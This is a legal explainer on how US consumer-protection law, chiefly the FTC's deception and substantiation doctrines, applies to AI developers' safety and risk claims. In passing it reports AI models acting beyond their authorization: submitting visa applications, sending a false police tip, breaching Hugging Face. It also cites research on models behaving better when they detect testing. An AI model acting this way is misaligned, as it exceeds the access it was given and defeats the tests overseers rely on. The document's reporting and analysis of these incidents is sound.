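# Legal Authority over Misleading Safety and Risk Claims by AI Developers

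## What developers say about safety, and who oversees them

AI developers make public safety claims, which are statements about how safe their models are, how they test them and how dangerous future models might become. They direct some claims at parents choosing a chatbot, some at investors reading a prospectus, and some at officials who want to know whether an incident is over. When a claim misleads its audience, the law may offer a remedy. Which law applies, and who can invoke it, depends largely on who received the claim and what they did because of it.

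The United States has no general AI regulator. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, the securities regulator and private plaintiffs can still act on misleading claims, mostly under laws written for advertising, investment and ordinary commerce. California and New York have added statutes aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Union's AI Office has powers of its own. A careless but sincere claim can violate consumer-protection statutes, which generally require no intent to deceive, but the main federal rule against securities fraud requires intent or something close to it. Most of the cases date from 2026, and courts have yet to decide them.

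### Five kinds of safety claim

Product safety claims tell customers what they will encounter in a finished product. They appear on product pages, in app stores and in advertisements. On September 29, 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT and told parents that a linked teenager's account would automatically get extra protections, including less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. An outsider can check a claim like this, at least roughly, by opening an account and testing the protections.

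Claims about testing and monitoring are harder to check because they concern work inside the company. They appear in blog posts, incident reports and messages to officials or business customers. On October 9, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told a White House task force about past incidents in which its models had used government and other systems without authorization. One test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the task force's account, which says, in the officials' own words, that Anthropic had informed it that "the activity has ceased, and there is no ongoing similar activity". Such an assurance is only as reliable as the company's monitoring, which had been slow in at least one case. *The Incident Report Is Becoming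 a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July and that the company detected it in late September.

A third group of claims consists of measured risk levels. Developers publish these in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their tests, risks and safeguards. Researchers, business customers, journalists and officials read them. The ratings can involve a lot of judgment. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, dated July 17, 2025, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level that triggers extra safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote the scale, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided what to do with an uncertain result.

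Developers make most of their safety promises in safety frameworks, which set out how they assess severe risks and what they will do at given levels of danger. These frameworks are meant for governments and the public, though employees and investors read them too. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A company can make a promise sincerely and later fail to keep it. It can also revise the framework, so anyone alleging a broken promise has to establish which version was in force and when.

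Finally, developers warn of danger in speeches, essays, testimony and securities filings. After a White House meeting on September 29, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated that AI has "very real risks", as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic told investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that autonomous capabilities could increase the potential for harm. Even a warning can create legal risk, because it records what the company believed at the time, and a plaintiff can compare it with a more reassuring claim the company made to customers.

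### The gap in federal oversight

A drug maker needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug, and an aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration. No federal agency has that role for general-purpose AI models. A developer can release a model and publish its system card without any federal official checking either.

The present administration has kept oversight voluntary. Its executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a framework that developers of the most capable models can choose to join. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it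 plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c) of the order, none of this can be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The process concerns cyber capability, and the order does not direct any official to compare a system card with the underlying test results. The administration finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

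The federal body closest to the subject is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Donald Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as an industry point of contact that facilitates testing and research, develops guidelines, helps companies write voluntary standards and makes voluntary agreements with them. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before deployment, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security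 Testing*.

The center can test a model when the developer agrees, but it has no power to demand access, block a release, impose a fine or order a company to correct a system card. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News also carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The story reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a developer announces that federal experts tested its model, readers have little way to learn what the experts tested or found.

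### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the federal center, did not sign.

Under the accord, as Mascellino described it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

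- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends), covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of the above

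The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Duball noted that no one announced an enforcement mechanism. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to codify the measures in legislation, but Congress remained at an impasse.

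Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path toward a self-regulatory standard but added that other questions of frontier AI governance remain open. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued in remarks that Duball quoted that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the harms. The accord's legal force is much clearer. A company that signs and then never hires an outside auditor has broken a pledge, but the accord itself provides no penalty for that.

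The pledge could still have legal consequences. If a signatory tells customers or investors that independent auditors check its controls, it has made a factual claim, and the general laws on misleading statements apply to that claim even if no law required the audit.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration's tone hardened within days. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The other leaders are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon; Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC.

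Anthropic's disclosure prompted the Force's first action. On October 9 its leaders declared that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, adding that "this notification and remediation process is not optional." *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the firms.

Unless the administration identifies a law behind it, the notification mandate looks like a strong demand that a company could refuse without breaking any rule the Force itself can enforce. The leaders' statement, which Curi and colleagues reproduced in full, refers to a "critical national security obligation" and to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. It cites no statute, does not define an incident, sets no deadline more exact than "immediately" and includes no penalty. The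 lack of a statute is a serious legal weakness. Since *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills, a president's power to command private companies has had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and a task force's press statement is neither.

Refusing might still be unwise, because several of the Force's leaders run agencies with their own powers, most obviously Ferguson's FTC.

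The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force used its first formal meeting to assign Michael to build the reporting system and to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss new laws or rules.

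A day later NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices include some of the definitions that the Force's statement lacked. As Hoefer explains, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and analyze root causes.

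Hoefer also points out that a candid report sets out what failed and when the company found out, which a regulator or plaintiff would want to know. If the company had meanwhile been telling customers that its controls worked, the report could become the main evidence against it. The Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That item comes from a software company's news page, which is weak support for so large a change. Even if it is accurate, urging federal agencies to hold back would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff.

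Where a statute does require reporting, the threshold can be high. After OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident fell below the state's legal threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organization GovAI.

### From investigation to judgment

The remaining oversight is enforcement after the fact, which involves three kinds of institution that news reports often confuse: federal agencies, state attorneys general and courts. A federal agency has only the powers Congress has given it. Within those limits it can investigate companies, and some agencies, including the FTC, can either hear a case internally or sue in federal court. A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, elected by voters in most states. The attorney general can investigate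 and sue under state law, but normally needs a court order to make an unwilling company pay a penalty or change its conduct. Courts decide the facts and the law only after an agency, an attorney general or a private party brings a dispute to them.

An investigation usually comes first. Officials may ask informally for information or issue a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents or testimony that precedes any lawsuit. The recipient can contest the demand, and the investigators may need a court order to enforce it. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI one day after the accord. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency issued a demand for testimony from Anthropic executives in late October. A demand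 means that officials have questions, and they can close the matter without accusing anyone.

If they do accuse a company, they file a complaint, which lists the alleged facts and the laws that the company allegedly broke. Private plaintiffs file complaints too, and need no investigation first. **A complaint proves nothing.** It is one side's account, written to persuade. In the class action over the Hugging Face breach, for instance, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated California's computer-access law, and the filing establishes only that they allege it. (The suit, as Duball summarizes it, is also a reminder that an AI incident can lead to litigation in which the central charge is about conduct and not about anything the company said.)

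The company will often ask the judge to dismiss the case. The judge then generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiff has shown that the legal theory is plausible but has not yet proved any facts. The two sides then exchange documents and question witnesses.

Many cases end in settlement. The company may agree to pay money, change its practices or accept outside monitoring, often without admitting wrongdoing. If the settlement is an agency or court order, the company can face penalties for breaching it later. But a settlement binds only the parties who signed it, and it is not a ruling that similar claims by other developers are unlawful.

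A judgment is different because a court has resolved the dispute. In a civil case, the plaintiff ordinarily has to show that the allegations are more likely true than not, either at trial or through evidence so one-sided that no trial is needed. Before the final judgment, a judge can grant a preliminary injunction, which orders a company to stop a practice while the case continues. The judge bases that order partly on a prediction about who will win, and the final judgment can go the other way. The losing side can appeal the final judgment.

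## When a safety claim is legally misleading

A court or agency needs a definition of "misleading" before it can hold a developer responsible for a misleading safety claim. In the United States, most of that definition comes from the FTC. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce and sets out a test for unfairness, but it does not define "deceptive". The Policy Statement on Deception (FTC, 1983), a letter sent to a House committee chairman that October, explains how the agency reads the word. It condenses decades of FTC decisions into three elements. First, there must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

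The letter is only guidance, and two commissioners dissented from it, but federal courts still rely on it and state laws often borrow from it. The District of Columbia's consumer-protection statute, for example, requires courts to give "due consideration and weight" to how the FTC and federal courts interpret deception. The FTC invoked that rule in late 2026 in its *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae*, which supported four oil companies that the District had sued over their advertising. The brief does not concern AI safety claims, but it shows how narrowly the agency's present leadership reads the 1983 test.

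### What a claim conveys

An express claim states its meaning directly. When a developer tells parents that a teenager's account blocks violent roleplay, the meaning is clear without a survey. To interpret an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole document, the nature of the claim and how phrases are placed next to each other. Listerine's label once had "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a line about colds and sore throats. In 1975 the FTC decided that the pairing led buyers to think the mouthwash would prevent or cure colds, although neither phrase promised that. A developer could create a similar impression by writing "outside experts attack every model we build" just above "our safest model yet". Some readers would conclude that the outside experts had judged the model the safest.

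When an implied meaning is less obvious, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey or expert testimony, that reasonable people take the claim that way. In July 2026 the agency proposed to treat undisclosed ideological steering of AI answers as deceptive. It inferred from several companies' marketing that the whole industry had promised the best output it could produce. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) accuses the agency of drawing this inference without the outside evidence it needed. It argues that regulators can do without such evidence only when an implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face" of the advertisement, and that they must examine each company's words separately.

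The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, which one court described as "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An accurate sentence in the body may not correct a false headline, because many people read only the headline. Fine print and routine disclaimers may not help either. A caveat on page 140 of a system card would therefore do little to correct a product page that calls the model secure. Prominent disclosure may help, however. The FTC accepted in its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that a company may avoid deception by being truthful about the aims of its model.

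There is a live dispute over which statements can be considered together when judging whether a company misled consumers. In the oil case, the FTC argues that net impression covers only the specific representations a consumer saw together, and that a plaintiff cannot add up years of corporate messaging. If courts agree, a plaintiff could not combine an AI developer's 2023 essay, 2025 system card and 2026 advertisement to show that it misled customers when no customer had read them together.

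A half-truth is a literally accurate statement that misleads because the speaker left something out. A developer tells a half-truth if it announces that "the model passed nine outside evaluations" but doesn't mention a tenth that the model failed. If the developer had published nothing about testing, its silence would be much harder to challenge. The FTC accepted in 1983 that an omission is not deceptive merely because consumers would have benefited from the information, and in the oil case it argues that the District must identify an actual misrepresentation, express or implied. This gives a cautious company a reason to say less. Silence can still break a law that requires disclosure, and the FTC may treat some omissions as unfair. Even when a company says nothing about a product, offering it for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose.

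### Whose understanding counts

A claim can be legally misleading if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most consumers read it correctly. If a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. Companies are not liable for unreasonable readings. In a 1963 decision, the FTC gave the example of the few people who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

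When a company directs a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. It judges prescription-drug advertising to doctors by what doctors know, and it gives extra protection to children and the seriously ill. The same statement about an AI model can therefore be acceptable in one place and misleading in another. A security researcher who reads in a system card that a model "resisted 98% of attacks" will check the methods section to see which attacks were tested. A parent who sees that figure in an app store will probably take it as a rate for ordinary use, so a company that copies it there may be making a different claim.

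The consumer standard poorly fits an assurance that a company gives privately to officials, because they are not buying anything. The standard becomes relevant if the company repeats the assurance to customers or publishes it where they will read it.

### Whether it matters to the buyer

The FTC presumes that some claims are material, including express claims, implied claims that the seller intended to make, and claims that significantly involve health or safety. Its 1972 decision on Firestone's tire advertising called for "scrupulous accuracy" about safety. The presumption seems to favor anyone challenging an AI developer's safety claim, but "safety" covers more in AI than it does in tires. A tire failure hurts the driver, and a chatbot's suicide safeguards similarly protect the user or the user's child. A rating of whether the model could help a stranger build a biological weapon concerns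 everyone, but it may not matter to a customer who wants help with spreadsheets. A company could use this difference to rebut the presumption.

The FTC has not always been strict about this element. It brought a case against Nomi, which tracked shoppers' phones, for promising an in-store opt-out that did not exist. The think tank ICLE (2017) complained that the FTC had found deception without establishing that the false promise mattered to consumers, which ICLE thought the 1983 statement should have prevented. The present FTC has moved toward the critics. It argues in the oil case that no presumption applies and that speculation about what consumers "might" have done is insufficient. A plaintiff suing over catastrophic-risk claims will therefore probably need evidence that the claims mattered to customers, such as a survey or a contract that the customer signed only after reviewing the system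 card.

A claim can also be material because it affects what customers do after the purchase. The FTC once challenged Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. If a developer says its agent always asks before deleting files, a customer may let the agent work unattended, so the claim is material even if the customer would have bought the product anyway.

None of the three elements concerns the company's intent. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead, not that anyone meant to deceive or was deceived. Sayyed, who disagreed with much of the 2026 proposal, agreed that motive is irrelevant and called the point well settled. A developer can therefore violate Section 5 with a false claim that its staff sincerely believed. Intent still helps to prove a case. The FTC presumes that consumers reasonably took the meaning the company intended, and it presumes materiality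 if the company knew or should have known that the claim was false.

### Evidence must come first

An advertiser can break the law by making an unsupported claim, even if the claim turns out to be true. The rule comes from the FTC's 1972 decision in *Pfizer*, about advertisements saying that a sunburn treatment numbed the nerves in burned skin. The Commission dismissed the complaint against Pfizer but announced that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for claims about what a product does. It reasoned that consumers should not have to take an "economic gamble" to find out whether a product works, according to BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021). *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note from the time, stressed that an unsupported claim would violate Section 5 "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true".

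The legal theory is that every objective claim implies that the company has grounds for it. In its later statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) required companies to have those grounds, and rely on them, before publishing the claim. Suppose a developer launches a model on Monday, claiming it "resists attempts to extract weapons instructions", but doesn't finish the relevant tests until Friday. The developer had no reasonable basis for the claim on Monday, even if the model does well on Friday. The FTC may still consider the Friday results when it decides whether to sue, whether earlier evidence was adequate, or how broad an order should be. If the results prove the claim true, the FTC will often take no action.

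A company that states its level of support must have at least that much. "Tests prove" requires tests that prove it. When the claim gives no level, the FTC weighs what are now called the *Pfizer* factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

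Most of these factors support a demanding standard for AI safety claims. Customers cannot run the tests themselves, and a false assurance about self-harm or hacking could contribute to serious injury. The benefit of truthful claims supports a less demanding standard, because such claims help buyers compare products, and an impossible standard would silence honest developers along with careless ones. Expert opinion is the least predictable factor. AI researchers have no agreed test for many of the dangers that developers describe, so each side in a case could find a credible expert witness.

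### What would substantiate "safe"?

An unqualified claim that a model is "safe" is nearly impossible to support. Developers test a model on a sample of conversations or tasks, and passing every test does not rule out failures in use. If a model fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% shows that, after *n* tests without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. So 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim that the model fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. A product that handles 10 million conversations a day could meet that limit and still fail in almost 10,000 of them.

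That calculation assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. The FTC challenged a similar mismatch in its case against Workado, a company selling a tool to detect AI-written text. According to Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI-Washing Cases*, the agency alleged that Workado advertised more than 98% accuracy across all types of text, but that testing found about 53% on nonacademic writing. *FTC Evaluating Deceptive Artificial Intelligence Claims* (DiResta, 2025) explains that the underlying model had allegedly been trained to classify only academic content. A chatbot developer would face the same objection if it tested only short English exchanges and then advertised general safety. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, so a developer can hardly claim now that this problem was unforeseeable.

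A harder problem is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that models sometimes recognized that they were being tested and took fewer covert actions when they did. If a model does this, the measured failure rate may be lower than the rate in real use, and thousands more tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Useful evidence would have to come from other sources, such as monitoring the model in real use or tests that it cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

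No court has settled how substantiation law applies to a model that can recognize when it is being tested. The most natural way to apply it is through the expert factor in *Pfizer*. Once specialists know that test awareness can distort results, a developer that ignores it will struggle to show a reasonable basis for a broad claim about how the model behaves in actual use. The developer could still make a narrow claim, such as "In 3,000 simulated conversations, our reviewers found no instructions for self-harm." The logs would support that claim, as long as the rest of the page did not imply a general guarantee.

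A single bad output does not prove deception. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC's 2026 proposal attributes a model's factual errors to technical and resource limits and does not treat the errors alone as violations of Section 5. A company violates Section 5 when it claims more than it could support.

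### Puffery, opinion and forecast

The rules on evidence apply only to objective claims. Puffery is praise that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and the FTC generally does not pursue it. Sayyed classifies slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, and "we care deeply about safety" is probably puffery too. In the oil case, the agency extends the category to advertising about corporate reputation and brand identity, which would cover much of what AI companies say about their missions.

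Context can turn praise into a factual claim. A company that called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" argued that this was puffery, but the FTC disagreed because the phrase lent credibility to the grossly exaggerated claims around it. "Our safest model yet" carries a similar risk because it compares the new model with earlier ones, and the developer has usually run the same safety tests on both. If the new model scored worse on most of them, puffery would be a weak defense.

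Developers also have some leeway to state honest opinions, as long as consumers understand whose opinion it is and what its limits are. The FTC still considers an opinion actionable if the speaker does not hold it or misrepresents its basis or their own qualifications, or if the listener reasonably takes it to imply facts. It also generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact, because people are entitled to rely on them.

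An AI developer is the leading expert on its own model, which few outsiders can examine. When it writes "we believe this model poses low risk", a reasonable reader would infer that it carried out a serious assessment and is not withholding a result that contradicts its belief. If staff never did the assessment, the words "we believe" will not keep the statement from being misleading. If they did it properly and outside scientists disagree with the conclusion, the statement is an opinion and probably lawful.

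The 1983 statement has no separate rule for forecasts, but its treatment of opinion readily applies to them. A forecast can imply that the speaker believes it and has some basis for it, and it may rest on claims about the present. The forecast "Our models will be able to run a company by 2028" does not become deceptive merely because it turns out to be wrong. If the developer adds, "Our internal results show that we are on track," that is partly a claim about existing results, which can be checked.

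### Promises, and promises rewritten

Telling the public about a voluntary commitment can make it enforceable. On July 21, 2023, seven AI companies agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. Within days, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), an article from the law firm Kelley Drye, pointed out that the FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, whether the promise is in a contract, a blog post or a public forum. Some of the commitments were specific enough to check, including internal and external testing for listed risks, and several companies had also repeated them on their own websites.

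The precedents come mostly from privacy. Companies could certify that they followed the Safe Harbor principles, a voluntary program for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. The FTC brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to comply, and it did the same under the program's successor, Privacy Shield. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million to settle charges that it had given users of Apple's Safari browser misleading privacy assurances. No law had required the companies to make these statements.

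The analogy is sound in principle but weaker in practice. A company's Safe Harbor certification has either lapsed or not, while the 2023 commitments, as the article conceded, used open-ended words such as "developing" and "prioritizing". Most of the privacy cases also ended in settlements, so judges rarely tested the theory. Users give a company personal data partly because of what it says about privacy, whereas few people choose a chatbot because its developer made a pledge to the president.

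Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* makes the same argument about the September 2026 White House accord, saying that the FTC can enforce the accord's commitments. The wording will matter here too. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's call for "robust internal controls", and almost any company can argue that its controls are robust. It is easier to check whether a company has kept the pledge to use an outside auditor.

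Developers also change their safety commitments. In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and committed to deploy only models it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards. On April 15, 2025, it replaced that version with one that allowed it to deploy a model with "High" capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It also removed persuasion from the framework's tracked categories. OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and that it would publicly acknowledge any such adjustment.

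A published change like this is probably lawful for future models, because the old framework described a policy and a reasonable reader expects a dated, numbered document to have later versions. The company's position is weaker if it departs from the old text before replacing it, or leaves the old promise on a sales page afterward. It also takes a legal risk if it applies new terms to people who relied on the old ones. Gateway Learning, the seller of *Hooked on Phonics*, had promised not to share customers' personal information, then revised its policy to allow sharing of data it had already collected. The FTC alleged that applying the change retroactively was unfair, and the company settled in 2004. An AI customer in the middle of a long contract might raise a similar complaint, but a member of the public who merely preferred the stricter framework would struggle to show that OpenAI took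 anything away.

### Can a warning be deceptive?

So far the worry has been that developers make their models sound too safe, but some critics accuse them of making AI sound too dangerous. In September 2026 Amodei warned that, unless the industry slowed down, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet within six to 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

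Such warnings could be deceptive because they also advertise the technology's power. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a company seeking an enormous valuation needs investors to believe its technology is enormously powerful, and that no technology is more powerful than one that could cause human extinction. Richard Seymour's Jacobin essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) also connects the warnings with a demand for unprecedented investment. Serazio thinks the warnings work as a sales pitch whether or not anyone intends them to, and consumer-protection law does not require intent. FTC staff have also warned companies about overstating what AI can do, as Fox Business' *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims* reported. If a developer tells banks that its hacking model is too dangerous for general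 release, but its own tests show ordinary performance, a bank that pays a premium for access has bought that access on a false description. Investors could be misled in the same way, though the legal test would then come from securities law.

Most warnings, however, are forecasts, and the people making them appear to believe them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote in a post quoted by Serazio that the fear inside the companies was "not a marketing stunt". Warnings can also put customers off, so it is odd to say that they trick people into buying. Many of them address policy. The FTC (2016) limited an enforcement policy on deceptive advertising to commercial speech, which it has authority to regulate, and an essay urging Congress to slow the industry down is hard to classify as commercial speech. FTC staff have also shown little interest in the subject.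 Their *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025) describes speculation about human extinction as "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns".

The objections are stronger for speeches, essays and testimony. Serazio and Seymour give reasons why a company might benefit from frightening people, but that benefit does not make a warning false, and neither identifies a customer who bought a product because of a false warning. Serazio's own research suggests that advertising to consumers relies on other appeals, since the themes he reports in more than 70 AI commercials include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The critics' argument becomes a legal one when a warning includes a specific claim about what a model can do now and the company uses it to sell access. If that claim is false, presenting it as an admission of danger does not make it lawful.

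### Five invented claims

The examples below use an imaginary developer and invented facts, with one statement of each kind. The results are predictions about how the test would apply.

A developer writes on its sign-up page for parents, "Teen accounts block all sexual roleplay." In its tests before launch, the filter stopped 97% of attempts. An ordinary parent would take "all" literally. Materiality is easy to show because the claim is express and concerns a child's safety. The developer's own evidence contradicts the claim, so the claim is false and lacks a reasonable basis. It is very likely deceptive, even if the marketing team honestly thought that everyone allows for a few failures. "Blocked 97% of attempts in our tests" would carry much less legal risk if the tests resembled what teenagers actually do.

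A brochure for business customers includes the sentence "Independent experts tested this model for dangerous capabilities before release." One outside firm had two days with an earlier version and did not examine biology. Every word of the sentence is arguably true, but a corporate buyer could reasonably understand it to mean that the experts tested the released version and covered the main dangers, which makes it a half-truth. The FTC might want a survey or testimony from buyers to establish that implied meaning. Materiality would be easy to show if purchasing departments used the sentence to approve the model, and the company's records would not support the implied claim. A finding of deception is likely, though the case would take more work than the teen accounts case.

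A company writes in its system card, "We rate the model's biological risk as Medium." The claim is probably not deceptive. The company followed its published method, disclosed the mixed results, described the basis for the rating accurately, and honestly holds the opinion. It chose the lower of two defensible ratings, and some outside biologists would have chosen "High", but the readers are mostly specialists who know that a rating involves judgment. Most ordinary subscribers would not change their behavior because of it. If the company had left out an internal test result that crossed its own "High" threshold, it would have misrepresented the basis of the opinion, and a laboratory that chose the model because of the rating would have a plausible complaint.

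Suppose a developer promises on its page for corporate customers, "We will not release a High-risk model until an outside auditor approves its safeguards." In June it releases one without approval, and two weeks later it deletes the promise. This is likely deceptive toward customers who relied on the page, even if the executives meant the promise when they wrote it. The wording is definite enough to check, and customers would reasonably treat it as the company's current practice. Those who asked about auditing before they signed could show that it mattered to them. The company had no basis for leaving the promise up once it had decided to release the model without approval, and deleting it later does not excuse the two weeks it stayed up after the release. If the company had clearly announced the change before the release, it would have had a good defense against claims by new customers,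 though existing contracts would raise separate questions.

Suppose an AI developer's chief executive tells a Senate committee, "Within two years, systems like ours could cause a global catastrophe." This is almost certainly not deceptive under the FTC's 1983 test. It is a forecast that the executive believes, and it makes no measurable claim about the current product, so there is little to substantiate. The senators are also not customers, so the statement influences no purchase. But suppose the sales team then tells a bank, "Our model can already break into any bank's network, which is why we limit access." That is an express claim about present performance, the bank would reasonably take it seriously, and it gives the bank a reason to pay. If the developer had tested the model on only three small practice networks, the FTC would have a strong case.

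## The Federal Trade Commission

Only the FTC can enforce Section 5. Customers and competitors cannot sue under it, so a deceptive safety claim becomes a Section 5 case only if the agency has jurisdiction over the developer and decides to act. A first violation usually leads to an order to stop, and heavy fines generally follow only if the company disobeys that order.

### Which organizations Section 5 covers

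Section 5 applies to people, partnerships and corporations whose conduct affects interstate or foreign commerce. Congress excluded several industries that have their own regulators, including banks, federal credit unions, airlines and common carriers such as telephone companies. These exclusions give AI developers little protection, because selling a model to a bank does not make the developer a bank. In *FTC v. AT&T Mobility* (2018), a federal appeals court held that the common-carrier exclusion protects only a company's common-carrier services, so Section 5 still covers a phone company's claims about its chatbot. The Act also applies to foreign developers whose conduct is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States, although the FTC may struggle to get documents or money from a company with no American assets.

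The FTC's jurisdiction over nonprofits is harder to establish because the Act covers a corporation only if it is "organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members", which excludes genuine charities. A public benefit corporation still counts as a business under this test. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Anthropic has stockholders and tries to make money for them, so the FTC has jurisdiction over it.

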